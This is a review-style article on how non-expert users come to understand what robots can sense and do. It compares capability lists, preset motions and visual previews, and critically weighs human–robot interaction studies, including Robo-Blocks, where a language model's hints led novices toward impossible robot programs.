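# Showing people what a robot can and cannot do: capability lists, preset motions and visual previews

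## What a user needs to know about a robot, and how to test whether they know it

In human–robot interaction, an end user is a person who uses or instructs a robot without training in robotics or programming. End users seldom know what their robot can do, so they have to guess, and they often learn that they guessed wrong only when the robot fails. To prevent this, designers have tried lists of the robot's abilities, preset movements to watch, simulated previews of a plan, and marks in the room that show where the robot's sight or reach ends. Any of these might help people understand the robot more accurately or might only improve their opinion of it, and researchers need a careful test to tell which.

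People can guess wrong about what a robot sees. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot tidying the middle of a table while a person watches a video at the right-hand end. The person asks, "Can you pass the cup?" The cup is at the left-hand end, and the robot has been busy and has not turned its head to scan the table. Its field of view, the angle within which its camera can see, is under 60 degrees (54.4 on Pepper, a humanoid research robot), compared with more than 180 for humans, so it has no record of the cup. People who judged this situation assumed that the robot had human eyesight and expected it to hand the cup over. The robot could turn its head and search, but if it looks right first, the person wonders why it is looking the wrong way.

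In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) showed 372 people online videos of Baxter, a two-armed robot, failing to hand over a cup that lay slightly out of its reach, without mentioning its reach. Viewers had expected the handover to work. They took a shake of the robot's head for disobedience, and 43 of them wanted an explanation so that they or the manufacturer could fix the robot, although it was working as built.

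### Four ways to be wrong

A robot may fail to bring someone a drink because it cannot see the cup or because it cannot reach it. The two failures look the same to the user, who can respond to the first by telling the robot where the cup is and to the second by pushing the cup closer. To choose the right remedy, the user needs to know which kind of limit the robot has hit, and there are four kinds of question to keep separate.

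A user needs to know what the robot can detect, and from where. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, call the difficulty of working this out the "perceptual belief problem", and note that robots' senses are diverse and often hard to infer. The user also needs to know which actions the robot can perform. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that can see a cup still can't pick it up, because it has no arm.

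A user also needs to know about feasibility, which is whether an action the robot has is possible here and now. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) has good examples in the lines its experimenters wrote for a robot to speak after a failure. In these lines, the object does not fit the gripper, is too heavy for the arm, or has to go on a shelf beyond the arm's reach. The robot can grasp, carry and place things, but not this object in this spot. In another line, the robot fails because a tag is not visible to it. That is a limit of both sensing and feasibility, so the two questions can overlap.

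The last question is how often the robot succeeds. Roboticists measure this with the task success rate, the share of attempts at a task that the robot completed. It matters most for robot foundation models, which turn instructions and camera images into robot actions across many tasks. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, expect that people will inevitably ask such robots to do tasks on which nobody has trained or evaluated them. These robots have no simple list of actions for a user to consult, so the answer to "Can it put a vase on a shelf?" is a success rate rather than a yes or no, and that rate may have been measured on a different object.

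A capability is something a particular robot can sense or do under stated conditions, and a limitation is where that ability ends. A plan-capability mismatch occurs when a request or program needs something the robot cannot sense or do. An action that fails one time in five does not count as a mismatch, but a user who expects it to succeed every time still misunderstands the robot.

### Mental models and the cues that feed them

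People make these guesses from a mental model, a working idea of what the robot senses, knows and can do, which they use to predict its behaviour. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, the design theorist Donald Norman (2013) describes a refrigerator with two compartments and two controls, labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator". One control set the only thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so adjusting either one changed the temperature in both. The labels would lead people to think that each control set the temperature of its own compartment, and with this wrong model Norman found it almost impossible to set the temperatures.

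Owners cannot question the designer, so they build their mental model of a robot from what Norman calls the system image: the device's look, its manual, its advertising and their experience with similar things. A humanoid robot's system image includes a face with two eyes. In most people's experience, things with two eyes can see a cup at the other end of a table, so they may expect the robot to see it too. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024) adds that people form mental models of a robot before they interact with it, and can keep wrong ones afterwards.

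Two terms from Norman's work recur in writing about robots. An affordance is what a particular agent could do with a particular object. A chair affords lifting to a strong adult but not to a small child. Norman explicitly counts robots as agents, so the term fits the feasibility question well. A cup affords grasping only to a robot whose gripper fits it and whose arm reaches it. Affordances in this sense exist whether or not anyone notices them. People notice signifiers, which *Signifiers, not affordances* (Norman, 2008) defines as any physically perceivable cues, deliberate or accidental. A flat plate on a door is a signifier for pushing. Signifiers can also mislead, and by this account Pepper's eyes do, because they accidentally suggest a wider field of view than its camera has.

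In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) had earlier described two gulfs between a user and a system. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goals and the commands the system accepts, and designers bridge it by making the commands match the way people think about the task. The gulf of evaluation lies between the state of the system and the person's understanding of it, and good displays bridge it. The paper was about screen software, where the function a user wants often exists but is hard to find or express. Robots add a more serious problem, in which the user expresses the goal perfectly but the robot has no function that can achieve it. Speech control may make this worse, because people can ask for anything once a robot accepts ordinary sentences, whether or not the robot can do it.

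### Too much and too little

People can overestimate or underestimate what a robot can do. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish a robot's true capability from its perceived capability. They write that people who overestimate a home robot end up disappointed, while people who underestimate it may refuse to let it touch their belongings and stop using it. The researchers' video experiments found a version of each mistake. People noticed when a robot's speed was doubled, but it hardly changed what they thought the robot could do. Giving the robot small talk about a basketball game raised their estimate of its physical abilities, although those abilities had not changed.

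Calibration is agreement between how capable a person thinks the robot is and how capable it actually is. It needs checking one ability at a time, because someone who assumes a robot has human abilities can overestimate one ability and underestimate another, and averaging the two errors can make that person look well calibrated. When Thellman and Ziemke drew an opaque curtain in front of a robot, 11 of the 13 viewers whose eye movements revealed a prediction assumed that the robot could not see through it. That is correct for a robot with an ordinary camera. For a robot with a sensor that penetrates cloth, it would be an underestimate, and the same viewers might well overestimate how wide the robot's view is.

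### What an interface could tell the user

Some end users go beyond single requests and write programs. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) describes a field that tries to let factory workers, carers or shop staff re-task a robot without learning about coordinate frames and motion planning. In one approach, the user demonstrates a skill and the robot learns to generalise from it. In the other, the user specifies a program in simplified form, for instance by typing sentences in natural language or joining graphical blocks on a screen; some systems offer the sentences to novices and the more expressive blocks to advanced users. With either approach, the program is typically built from primitives, basic robot actions such as "grasp" or "move to pose". Fetching the cup might take five or six of them. If every block on the screen stands for a real primitive,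 the user cannot ask for an action the robot lacks, but can still tell it to grasp a cup that it has not detected or that is too wide for its gripper.

Three kinds of interface aim to prevent such plans, and even in principle they give the user different information. A capability list is a written, spoken or menu-based statement of the robot's available actions, sensors and limits. A preset motion is a ready-made movement that the user picks from a library and watches the robot perform. A visual preview is a picture, animation or simulation of what the robot will do, shown before it acts.

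| | What does it sense? | Which actions does it have? | Is this possible here and now? | How often does it succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability list | Yes, if it covers the sensors and their limits | Yes | Only if something keeps it up to date with the room | Yes, if it includes measured rates |
| Preset motion | Hardly; a fixed movement may need no sensing | Yes, by showing them | Partly, if the robot performs it on the real object | Only after many repetitions |
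| Visual preview | Only if it draws what the robot has detected | Only those in the plan | Yes, if the simulation matches the room | No, if it shows a single run |

The conditions in the table matter because a preview can show an action that the real robot cannot perform. Suppose a user adds a cup to the simulated scene by hand because they can see one on the real table. The animated robot picks it up, but the real robot does not, because it has never detected a cup. To answer the feasibility question, an interface needs a feasibility check, an automatic test of whether this robot can carry out this action on this object now.

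### A yardstick for the evidence

Researchers have counted very different things as success for these interfaces. From weakest to strongest, the outcomes are:

1. The user likes the robot, trusts it or feels comfortable around it.
2. The user feels that they understand it.
3. The user can recall what it can and cannot do.
4. The user correctly predicts what it can do in a given case.
5. The user makes fewer impossible plans.

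An interface can make people like a robot more and feel they understand it better without improving their predictions or plans. Much of liking has nothing to do with capability, and a pleasant voice or a friendly face can be enough to increase it. *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) argues that human-like design may please users at first but still hurt their ability to anticipate what the robot can do.

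People find it harder to distrust their own feeling of understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), which covers explanations of AI systems generally, predicts that how well people think they have understood will differ from how well they have, partly because they do not know what they are missing. Psychologists call one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth: people are confident that they understand a complex system until they have to use that understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes work in which people consistently rated their understanding lower after being asked to apply it. A questionnaire given straight after a demonstration, before people have had to apply what they learned, can therefore record misplaced confidence. Adding more explanation does not solve the problem, because, as *Principles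 of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns, it may just make a system feel more trustworthy.

Sheidlower and colleagues asked online participants, 101 after exclusions, to predict how a robot arm would do on 16 household tasks, then showed them a video of each attempt. Before predicting, participants saw some combination of four facts: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts for a similar task. Every kind of information made participants feel better equipped to judge the robot, but only the estimated success rate improved their predictions. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time.

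That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The tasks had an average success rate of about 66%, and the researchers chose videos of successes and failures to match the real rates, so a viewer who always predicted success would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, because the researchers inferred yes-or-no predictions from confidence ratings instead of asking for them, and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure. Still, the "estimates" were actual measured success rates, about as good as any robot could offer, and people felt well informed by them.

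People can also remember a fact about a robot without using it to predict what the robot will do. Thellman and Ziemke filmed a humanoid robot in front of two baskets, one with a ball in it. Somebody drew a curtain across the robot's view and moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball, and an eye tracker recorded which of its arms the viewer glanced at in advance. One group had just read a plain statement of the robot's senses, for example that it could not see through things that are transparent to humans. Their glances were correct in 24 of 38 cases (63%), against 16 of 36 (44%) for people who had read nothing, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. The benefit was clear in only one of the three trials. With so few usable glances, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so it is poor evidence that telling people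 is useless. But the readers had seen the statement moments earlier, so forgetting is unlikely to explain why they did not reliably use it.

Watching worked better in a separate experiment with the same baskets, where correct glances rose from 26% in the first round to 64% in the second and stayed around 70% after that. But as *Micro-entries* (2020) notes of prediction tasks in general, a person can predict a result without understanding why it happens. A viewer might learn that this robot always finds the ball without learning what it can see, and then be unable to predict what it will do once the scene changes. Better tests therefore use cases people have not seen and record confidence separately from accuracy, as Wang and colleagues did in their experiment on field-of-view marks.

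Plans are the strongest evidence because they show which beliefs a person acts on. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, had people steer an avatar past a virtual agent on a grid, and found that their moves revealed their beliefs about the agent. Someone who correctly answers a quiz question about gripper width may still forget it when asking for a drink, because they are thinking about the drink.

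A fall in impossible plans can also mislead. A menu that offers only feasible actions will reduce impossible plans even if the user has learned nothing. That is a good result for a user who wants the robot to fetch a cup, but it is little help in predicting what they will ask of the next robot. Or people may make fewer impossible requests because they have become timid and ask for almost nothing, so a count of impossible plans means little without a count of the possible ones that people stopped making.

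## Surveys and experiments on what people expect of an unfamiliar robot

People who haven't been told what a robot can do have little to go on except its body. In *Design Metaphors for Understanding User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments*, Dennler, Ruan and colleagues (2021) collected pictures of 165 existing social robots and ran three online surveys about them. In the survey on abilities, which had 805 participants, people expected the most of robots with human-like bodies, less of machine-like ones and least of animal-like ones. Expected powers of perception also rose with apparent age, from −0.45 for robots that people likened to a baby to 0.67 for a "toddler" and 1.23 for a "person", on a scale that runs through zero. People also expected taller robots to perceive more.

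When people expected a robot to see and hear well, they usually also expected it to move around and handle objects well (the correlation across robots was 0.63). This may be partly justified, since an expensive robot may have more of all these abilities. But many robots don't fit the pattern. Furhat, for instance, is a talking head with a very expressive projected face, and it can't move from its spot. Dennler and colleagues did not check people's ratings against what the robots could really do, so their surveys show which robot bodies raise expectations but not which expectations are wrong.

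They also found no strong correlation between how much people liked a robot and any ability they expected of it, which matters for every questionnaire in this field. Consistent with this, *Freedom comes at a cost?* reports that varying a robot's face and voice between adult-like, child-like and robot-like changed how warm it seemed at first glance but had no significant effect on how competent it seemed. Changing only a robot's face may affect what people expect of it much less than changing its body.

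A robot's shape also affects how people expect it to explain its actions. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm and gripper but looks little like a person; the humanoid Nao; or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. Participants read descriptions of ten things the robot had done around the house and wrote the explanation they would expect from it. The share of explanations implying that the robot had a mind was 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine.

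The rise is real but small. More surprisingly, nearly two-thirds of the explanations for a machine-like robot credited it with perceiving, wanting or knowing something. But the coding was generous, counting "The fridge was empty" as a sign of perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as a sign of desire. Plenty of people would say that the heating came on because the room was cold, without thinking that a thermostat has a mind. Participants almost never mentioned feelings (four explanations out of 1,800), and they referred to sensors and scanning more often for the Toyota robot than for the other two.

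Even the loose phrasing can mislead a user. Someone who thinks the robot bought milk because it saw an empty fridge will expect it to notice the next empty fridge, but it won't if it was following a weekly timetable.

### Guessing what a robot knows

Thellman and Ziemke explain in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that the problem covers what a robot knows as well as what it can sense. A robot that saw a cup on the table five minutes ago may still have it recorded there after somebody has put it in the sink.

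Two further versions of Thellman and Ziemke's experiments with a ball and two baskets make it less certain that people simply assume a robot has human senses. In one, the curtain in front of the robot was transparent. Anyone who assumed human eyesight should have expected the robot to see the ball move, but of the ten viewers whose glances revealed a prediction, six expected it to notice the move and four expected it to miss it. This split is close to chance, though ten viewers are too few to reveal anything but a very strong tendency.

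In the other version, the curtain was opaque but the baskets made distinctive noises, so a person behind the curtain could have worked out where the ball had gone. In the printed results, all eight usable glances went to the robot's left arm, which under the paper's scheme means the viewer thought the robot had *not* heard the ball move. Thellman and Ziemke conclude the opposite, that viewers thought the robot could tell from the noises where the ball was. Either "left" is a misprint or the conclusion is backwards, and the result is weak evidence until that is settled.

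People can also wrongly assume that a robot keeps track of what they believe. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) points out that robots arguably act on beliefs about things in the room and have no working model of anyone else's mind. For example, a user who tells a robot "no, the other one" is relying on it to know which cup the user thinks it meant.

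### Films, books and conversation

*Warning*, a paper about misleading robot design, describes how novices form expectations of a robot from its appearance, its movements and what they remember from the media. It gives the example of a humanoid robot that people expect to hold a conversation.

In *Older adults' communication with an interactive humanoid robot*, Strutz, Perotti and colleagues (2024) had 21 people aged 65 and over play memory and guessing games in person with the robot Pepper. Seven said they had expected a real dialogue, and 15 said they did not get one. One participant blamed their expectations on a book "where the robots could already do everything". Almost nobody had thought about gestures beforehand, and the only two comments about movement predicted that it would not be fluid. Afterwards, the gestures were among the things participants praised most.

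Two details of the study weaken this evidence. The interviews took place after the games, so interviewees were recalling their expectations, and disappointment may have affected their memories. Data protection rules also restricted Pepper's internet access, which limited its ability to communicate on the day.

Some expectations concern what a robot might do to people or remember about them. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, held workshops about robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. The 22 participants were visitors to a science festival, women computer scientists at a conference and a few humanities researchers. One festival visitor listed "getting attacked by the robot" as a risk, and the research team suspects that media stories influenced this answer. A humanities researcher thought that people would want the robot to recognise them and would be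 disappointed if they had to explain again who they were. Designers can do more about the second worry, because some robots can remember a person and others can't, and a user cannot tell which from the robot's face. However, the worksheet asked directly about safety and emotions, so these answers show what people can imagine when prompted, not how many expect it unprompted.

Chatbots are probably changing what people expect of robots. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has good reason to expect a talking robot to follow a conversation, but much less reason to expect it to find a cup. They may expect both anyway, since in *Perceived Robot Capability* small talk about basketball raised people's estimates of a robot's physical abilities. There is little direct evidence of how chatbots affect these expectations. Kopecka and Such suggest studying ChatGPT-like conversation as a further source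 of human-likeness, but their own participants saw only a picture and some text. Dennler's surveys predate ChatGPT, so overall expectations may have changed since then, even if the ranking of robot bodies still holds.

According to the University of Skövde's *What do you expect from a social robot*, Julia Rosén's research there found that people who have dealt with robots directly have different expectations of them than people who know them second-hand, and that expectations keep changing over time.

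### Raising and lowering expectations on purpose

A designer might try to set people's expectations of a robot deliberately. In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) gave 24 people high or low expectations of a robot pet, either the toy dinosaur Pleo or the robot dog AIBO. People with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent. This was the opposite of what two well-known ideas predicted. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, an expectation helps to make itself come true, and in confirmation bias, people notice whatever fits what they already think.

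This result rests on only about six people for each combination of robot and description. Rutjes (2013), in *Expectations and Human-Robot Interaction*, a student thesis at the University of Twente, found the reverse: high expectations were self-confirming, and people who held them also saw the robot as more human. Rutjes recommends repeating the study with other robots, which seems right. Neither result shows whether people judged the robot's abilities accurately. Those abilities don't change with the description, so a higher competence rating may be a better or worse estimate of them.

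*Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 200 people watched a two- to three-minute film of a Pepper or Furhat robot working in a restaurant. Some saw a version where everything went smoothly, and others saw one where the robot misheard people, behaved rudely and shut down halfway through. On a seven-point scale, median ratings of the robot's ability to perceive and interpret things were about a point higher after the smooth version (3.71 against 2.71 for Pepper, and 4.0 against 2.85 for Furhat).

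The researchers treat this as proof that short films can set expectations. A simpler reading is that people were learning about the robot, since someone who has just watched Pepper mishear an order has good reason to think less of its hearing.

In a second experiment, 415 people watched one of these films and then saw the same robot fail at several things in a museum. Half of them saw the robot apologise and give a reason. The explanations improved people's opinion of Furhat, mostly among those with low expectations, but had little effect on their opinion of Pepper. Nobody had to predict what the robot would do next, so the experiment can't show whether people learned anything from the explanations.

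Changing the robot's performance has had surprisingly weak effects. In *Effects of Robot Capability on User Acceptance*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 16 people two videos of HERB, a home robot with arms, microwaving a meal. HERB took almost five minutes in one video, partly because it made extra movements to work out where its hand was, and under a minute in the other, where it skipped those movements. Participants then rated how much they would want each robot to do various household jobs. The average rating was 2.98 out of 5 for the slower robot and 3.21 for the faster one.

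That difference was statistically significant across all the ratings, but not in any of the eight separate task comparisons. The type of job usually mattered more. One viewer found the fast robot less methodical, and another worried that it would spill coffee. A third preferred to do their own laundry, which lowers the rating regardless of what they thought the robot could do.

### Novices with their hands on the robot

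*A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (Liang, Pellier and colleagues, 2018) describes an early trial of the ideas behind a programming system called iRoPro. Participants handled a robot instead of watching a video. Eleven people, six of them beginners with no computing experience beyond office software, taught the two-armed robot Baxter to move a block from one marked spot to another by guiding its arm. Baxter's resulting "action model" consisted of the conditions that must hold before the action and the effects that hold afterwards. For example, a block must be on the first spot before the move and is on the second spot after it.

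The experimenters then put another block on the destination. The model did not require that spot to be empty, but almost half of the participants expected Baxter to take the obstacle into account. *iRoPro* (Liang, Pellier and colleagues, 2021) puts the number at five and reports that some users made "wide assumptions about the robot's capabilities". The mistake is understandable, since Baxter had a camera on its arm and any person who had learned to put a block on a spot would notice that the spot was taken. No participant pointed out the missing condition at the start, but all of them found it easily after watching the move go wrong.

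Later the participants saw Baxter swap two blocks by first moving one to a spare spot. A planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, made this possible by reusing the single move they had taught. Those with no experience of planners had not expected Baxter to manage the swap, and they all called the robot intelligent when it did.

In a session of about half an hour, a small group of people overestimated a robot's common sense and underestimated its ability to solve puzzles. People seem to judge how hard a task is for a robot by how hard it would be for a person. A person notices a full spot without thinking and needs a moment to plan the swap, but the swap was the easier task for Baxter once it had the right conditions.

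The experimenters simulated the functions that Baxter lacked, including the planner. This matters little for what participants expected, since they didn't know about the simulation. Satisfaction scores can miss mistaken expectations, which should concern anyone who relies on them. All 11 participants were happy with the process and said they had taught Baxter a new task, including those who had been wrong about what it would do.

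### Is it safer to promise less?

Paepcke and Takayama's result suggests underselling a robot when in doubt. Yadollahi and colleagues describe a theory that supports this, called expectancy-disconfirmation theory. It holds that satisfaction depends on how performance compares with what a person expected, so the same performance is more satisfying when expectations are lower. But the theory concerns satisfaction, not whether people's expectations are accurate.

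A user who underestimates a robot misses out on the jobs they never ask it to do. Suppose the user gains *B* from a successful fetch, loses *C* from a failed one, and thinks the robot will succeed with probability *p*. Asking makes sense when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* is above *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time. If the item is a jacket and a failure is as bad as a success is good, the threshold for asking is 50%. A user persuaded that the robot succeeds only 40% of the time won't ask and loses a useful service, so underselling the robot is a poor policy here. A user who believes the rate is 95% is also wrong, but makes the right decision by asking. If the item is instead a full cup of coffee carried over a laptop, and a failure is nine times as bad as a success is good, the threshold rises to 90%. Underselling is then sensible, because the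 first user still won't ask, while the second will ask and risk the laptop.

Underestimates also tend to last longer than overestimates. Overestimates tend to be corrected when the robot fails, as happened when Baxter ignored the occupied spot. But a user who underestimates a robot doesn't make the request, so nothing happens to change their mind. If the Baxter session had stopped before the swap, the novices would have left believing that the robot couldn't plan, and might have programmed every swap by hand. Pepper's gestures could surprise people only because the robot made them without being asked.

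### From ratings to behaviour

With questionnaires and videos, researchers can show cheaply, with hundreds of people, that one body or description raises expectations more than another. These methods are much worse for establishing what any one person believes, partly because the answer depends on how the researcher asks. Kopecka and Such contrast their results with earlier work in which people who were asked outright credited robots with minds only once the robots looked sufficiently human. Their own participants, who were never asked, implied a mind in most explanations for all three robots. It isn't obvious whether people's direct answers or their explanations would better predict what they do with a robot at home.

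Thellman and Ziemke also showed people videos, and they think their findings should largely carry over to real encounters. They cite two decades of research in which people's ability to reason about another's beliefs hardly depended on whether the other was a doll, a filmed person or someone in the room. That research supports the claim that people can reason about a filmed robot. It gives less reason to think that people's first guess about the robot's sensors would stay the same once they met it, and Thellman and Ziemke accept that people face to face with a robot can test it or ask it questions.

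Participants in live experiments arrive with expectations shaped by their past experience. The University of Skövde's *Julia Rosén* page warns that these expectations can be a confounding variable, a difference between people that distorts a comparison. Random assignment evens out such differences in groups of a hundred, but in groups of six, two people who have already played with a robot dog could produce the whole effect.

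People can also act more cautiously than their beliefs about a robot would suggest. Someone who rates a robot's eyesight highly may still hold a cup up to its camera before asking for a drink, to make sure the robot sees it, and a rating scale would not record this.

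## What novices planned when the robot's abilities were on the screen

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-Blocks*, asked 14 novices with no more than beginner's programming skills to invent a scene for Misty, an inexpensive social robot, then program it and run it on the real machine. Although they had all watched a live demonstration of some of Misty's abilities, and a description of what it could do stayed on the screen while they planned, they wrote stories that the robot could not perform.

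### From a story to a program

Each session lasted one and a half to two and a half hours. After a short video lecture on social robots and storyboards, an experimenter introduced Misty and used the robot's own control software to show some of its abilities. Participants then sketched a storyboard on paper for ten minutes before opening Robo-Blocks, which takes a user from a story to a working program in four phases.

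In the first phase, participants turned their idea into a written story by chatting with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had a checklist of things to cover, such as characters, actions and emotions, and a button for suggestions. The description of Misty's abilities was on the same screen. In the second phase, the model split the story into programming goals such as "Have Misty greet the user" and added hints about which blocks to use. The model's instructions for this phase described Misty's abilities and the available blocks. Participants then joined blocks for speech, facial expressions and gestures, which they could test in a simulator, and finally ran the program on Misty. They had 20 minutes for the story and another 20 for the rest.

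*Event Types*, part of Misty Robotics' documentation for the robot, lists touch, bump and distance sensors, along with software that recognises faces and key phrases. Sato and colleagues left all of this out of Robo-Blocks to keep the tool simple, so Misty could act out a script but could not react to anybody. In their own example of a typical project, Misty asks how a study session is going and responds with encouragement. Without a way to hear the answer, Misty would have to give the same encouragement whatever the person said.

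### Where the plans broke down

Four of the 14 participants could not program a task because the model's hint relied on a function that did not exist. One of them seems to have been P09, who wanted Misty to go off every hour. The model's suggestion mentioned a timer block that did not exist. Two participants had the model regenerate tasks because the robot lacked the function they needed. Sato and colleagues don't say whether these two groups overlap, or how many of the 14 stories contained something impossible, so readers can't calculate the rate of impossible plans from the paper.

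Some participants searched folder after folder for a block that a hint had described. Sato and colleagues based a fictional user, "Franka, the Frustrated", on this experience. Franka is writing a story about Misty playing music at a party. She gets a hint from the model to choose a song, but the audio folder has no songs. She searches every other folder, then gives up. Three more personas show how much people relied on the model. "Iyori, the Independent Builder" ignores its help, "Daku, the Dependent" follows it step by step, and "Harry, the Hint Collector" reads all the hints before he starts.

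Participants could make impossible plans even when they ignored the model. The researchers classed P02 as independent during the story phase, yet P02 said that writing the story had "led me astray" about what the robot could do. But three participants felt that the model had pushed their stories towards things Misty could not do. The hourly alarm was P09's idea, and the model wrongly confirmed that it would work.

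No participant reported disagreeing with the model during the story phase, when many of the impossible ideas were added. One reported disagreeing while setting goals and four while programming, at least two of them because the model's suggestions did not match the robot's abilities. Participants still rated the whole system fairly well, giving it 74 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire and 5.9 out of 7 for ease of learning.

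### The robot's limits and the tool's limits

The missing hourly alarm looks like a limit of the blocks in Robo-Blocks rather than of the robot, although Sato and colleagues describe it as outside Misty's current capabilities. Misty Robotics' *Hello World Tutorial Series* teaches beginners a timer command that triggers an action after a chosen number of milliseconds. A programmer would also have to raise the time limit in the tutorial's sample settings, which would cancel a program after ten minutes.

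P02 complained that Misty "had no capability to understand its environment". This was a fair description of Misty as Robo-Blocks users experienced it, although the hardware has plenty of sensors. The difference matters when writing a capability list, because a list copied from the manufacturer would include face recognition, for which Robo-Blocks had no block. The opening demonstration may have misled people in the same way, because it ran on Misty's own software and could have included abilities that Robo-Blocks did not offer.

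### Why the description was not enough

Robo-Blocks did not make people use the description. It stayed on the screen beside the story whether or not the story was possible, and the researchers did not test whether anyone had read it. Some participants may have ignored it, and others may have read it but failed to apply it. Similarly, viewers in Thellman and Ziemke's experiment who had just read about a robot's senses still often looked at the wrong arm.

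Participants also first saw the written description of the robot's abilities after they had drawn their storyboards. For nine of the 14, working with the model added detail to the story but did not change its setting, characters or actions. To benefit from the description, participants would have had to look for faults in an idea they already liked.

The simulator came later still, once the story was finished and the model had turned it into goals. Even an earlier simulation could never have shown Misty trying to recognise a guest and failing, because the simulator could play only the blocks that a user had assembled. Users ran into that limit when they could not find a block, which might mean that the robot couldn't do something or that they had opened the wrong folder.

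P02 was clear about what a description of the robot should say: "The most important thing would be to say it doesn't know its environment." A list can accurately include speaking, waving and changing expression, and readers may still assume that the robot will notice when somebody walks in, because they wouldn't think to check a list of gestures for that ability. Characters in social stories often respond to one another, so one sentence about what the robot cannot sense could rule out more impossible plans than a complete list of its movements.

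Users can misunderstand even a correct list of actions. *User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (2017), a study of a different programming tool, traces most problems either to a confusing interface or to a gap between what users thought an operation meant and what the robot would try to do. The CoSTAR researchers planned to replace their opening demonstration with 10 to 15 minutes of hands-on instruction. That might have helped in Robo-Blocks too, since someone who tried to get Misty to react to a wave would soon learn that it doesn't.

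### What the participants asked for

In the interviews, P02 and P05 suggested a list of capabilities or preset motions, and P12 suggested visual previews. These suggestions came from only three participants, and Sato and colleagues did not test them.

The participants had already had something like all three: a written description on the screen, a demonstration of some of Misty's movements, and a simulator that could show what their program would do. They may have overlooked the description, or wanted the same information at a different moment. Sato and colleagues say that it was always visible while people wrote their stories and set their goals, but they don't say this about the programming phase, when people were searching through folders. A library of motions to watch would have been useful then, but less useful for P02's main complaint, because a robot can wave without detecting whether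 anyone is in the room.

### How much 14 people can tell us

A few clear failures are enough to show that people can still plan impossible things when a description is on the screen. Every participant had the description, so the study can't show whether it helped at all or how many people would have got stuck without it.

It is also a poor guide to how common the problem is. Four out of 14 is 29%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 58%, and even that assumes the volunteers were a random sample of novices.

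Small studies are much better for discovering that a problem exists. If a problem affects one user in five, the chance that at least one of 14 people encounters it is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. For a problem that affects one user in twenty, the chance falls to 51%.

Sato and colleagues stopped recruiting at 14 because new participants had stopped adding anything new (saturation). This may have been slightly early. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, re-examined five health studies and found that 90% of the eventual topics took between 15 and 23 interviews to come up. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* cites a case in which themes stopped appearing by the twelfth interview, but those interviewees were fairly similar and the questions were narrow. The Robo-Blocks participants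 varied widely in age, and their interviews lasted only 5 to 16 minutes. Sato and colleagues probably heard all the main complaints, but their list of suggested remedies may well be incomplete.

Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) used a comparison group in *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*. They told 32 people at the US Naval Research Laboratory that a robot could carry dishes to and from them and open a cupboard, then gave them ten minutes to program it to help clean up after a dinner. Participants specified the results they wanted, such as a clean plate in the cupboard, and a planner worked out the actions. Seventeen of them could open a screen that showed these actions step by step, and the other 15 could not.

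Eight of the 17 people who had the extra screen and six of the 15 who didn't produced a correct or nearly correct plan, fewer than half of each group. Knowing what the robot could do was not enough here either, though many of the mistakes were of a different kind. For example, a user might forget to make the robot wait until a dish was on the drying rack. The robot would then look for the dish on the counter, fail to find it and stop. But the extra screen significantly reduced the number of steps a person would have had to do for the robot.

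Four people who had the screen never opened it or did nothing with it, and their plans could achieve an average of only 0.75 of the four objectives. The eight who used it as intended averaged 3.6. This gap exaggerates the benefit of looking, because the researchers sorted people into these groups partly by the quality of their plans. Two other people relied heavily on the screen and still averaged 0.5. Even so, Porfirio and colleagues sensibly conclude that feedback should appear as soon as the user changes the program, without the user having to look for it. The description in Robo-Blocks, like their screen, helped only the people who chose to consult it.

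### Programming a robot on the fly

In Robo-Blocks, people spent most of an hour on one scene. At home, they are more likely to think of a job and want the robot to start on it right away. On-the-fly end-user programming aims to let them create a robot program spontaneously, easily and quickly. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how 21 people used Tabula, a tablet program for this kind of programming.

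A Tabula user speaks a command and then draws a path on a map of the building. For example, they might say "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draw a line to the garage and then to the kitchen. The software infers that the robot must first grab the groceries, adds that step in the garage, and picks a kitchen cabinet to put them in. The user can then read the finished program as a list of steps.

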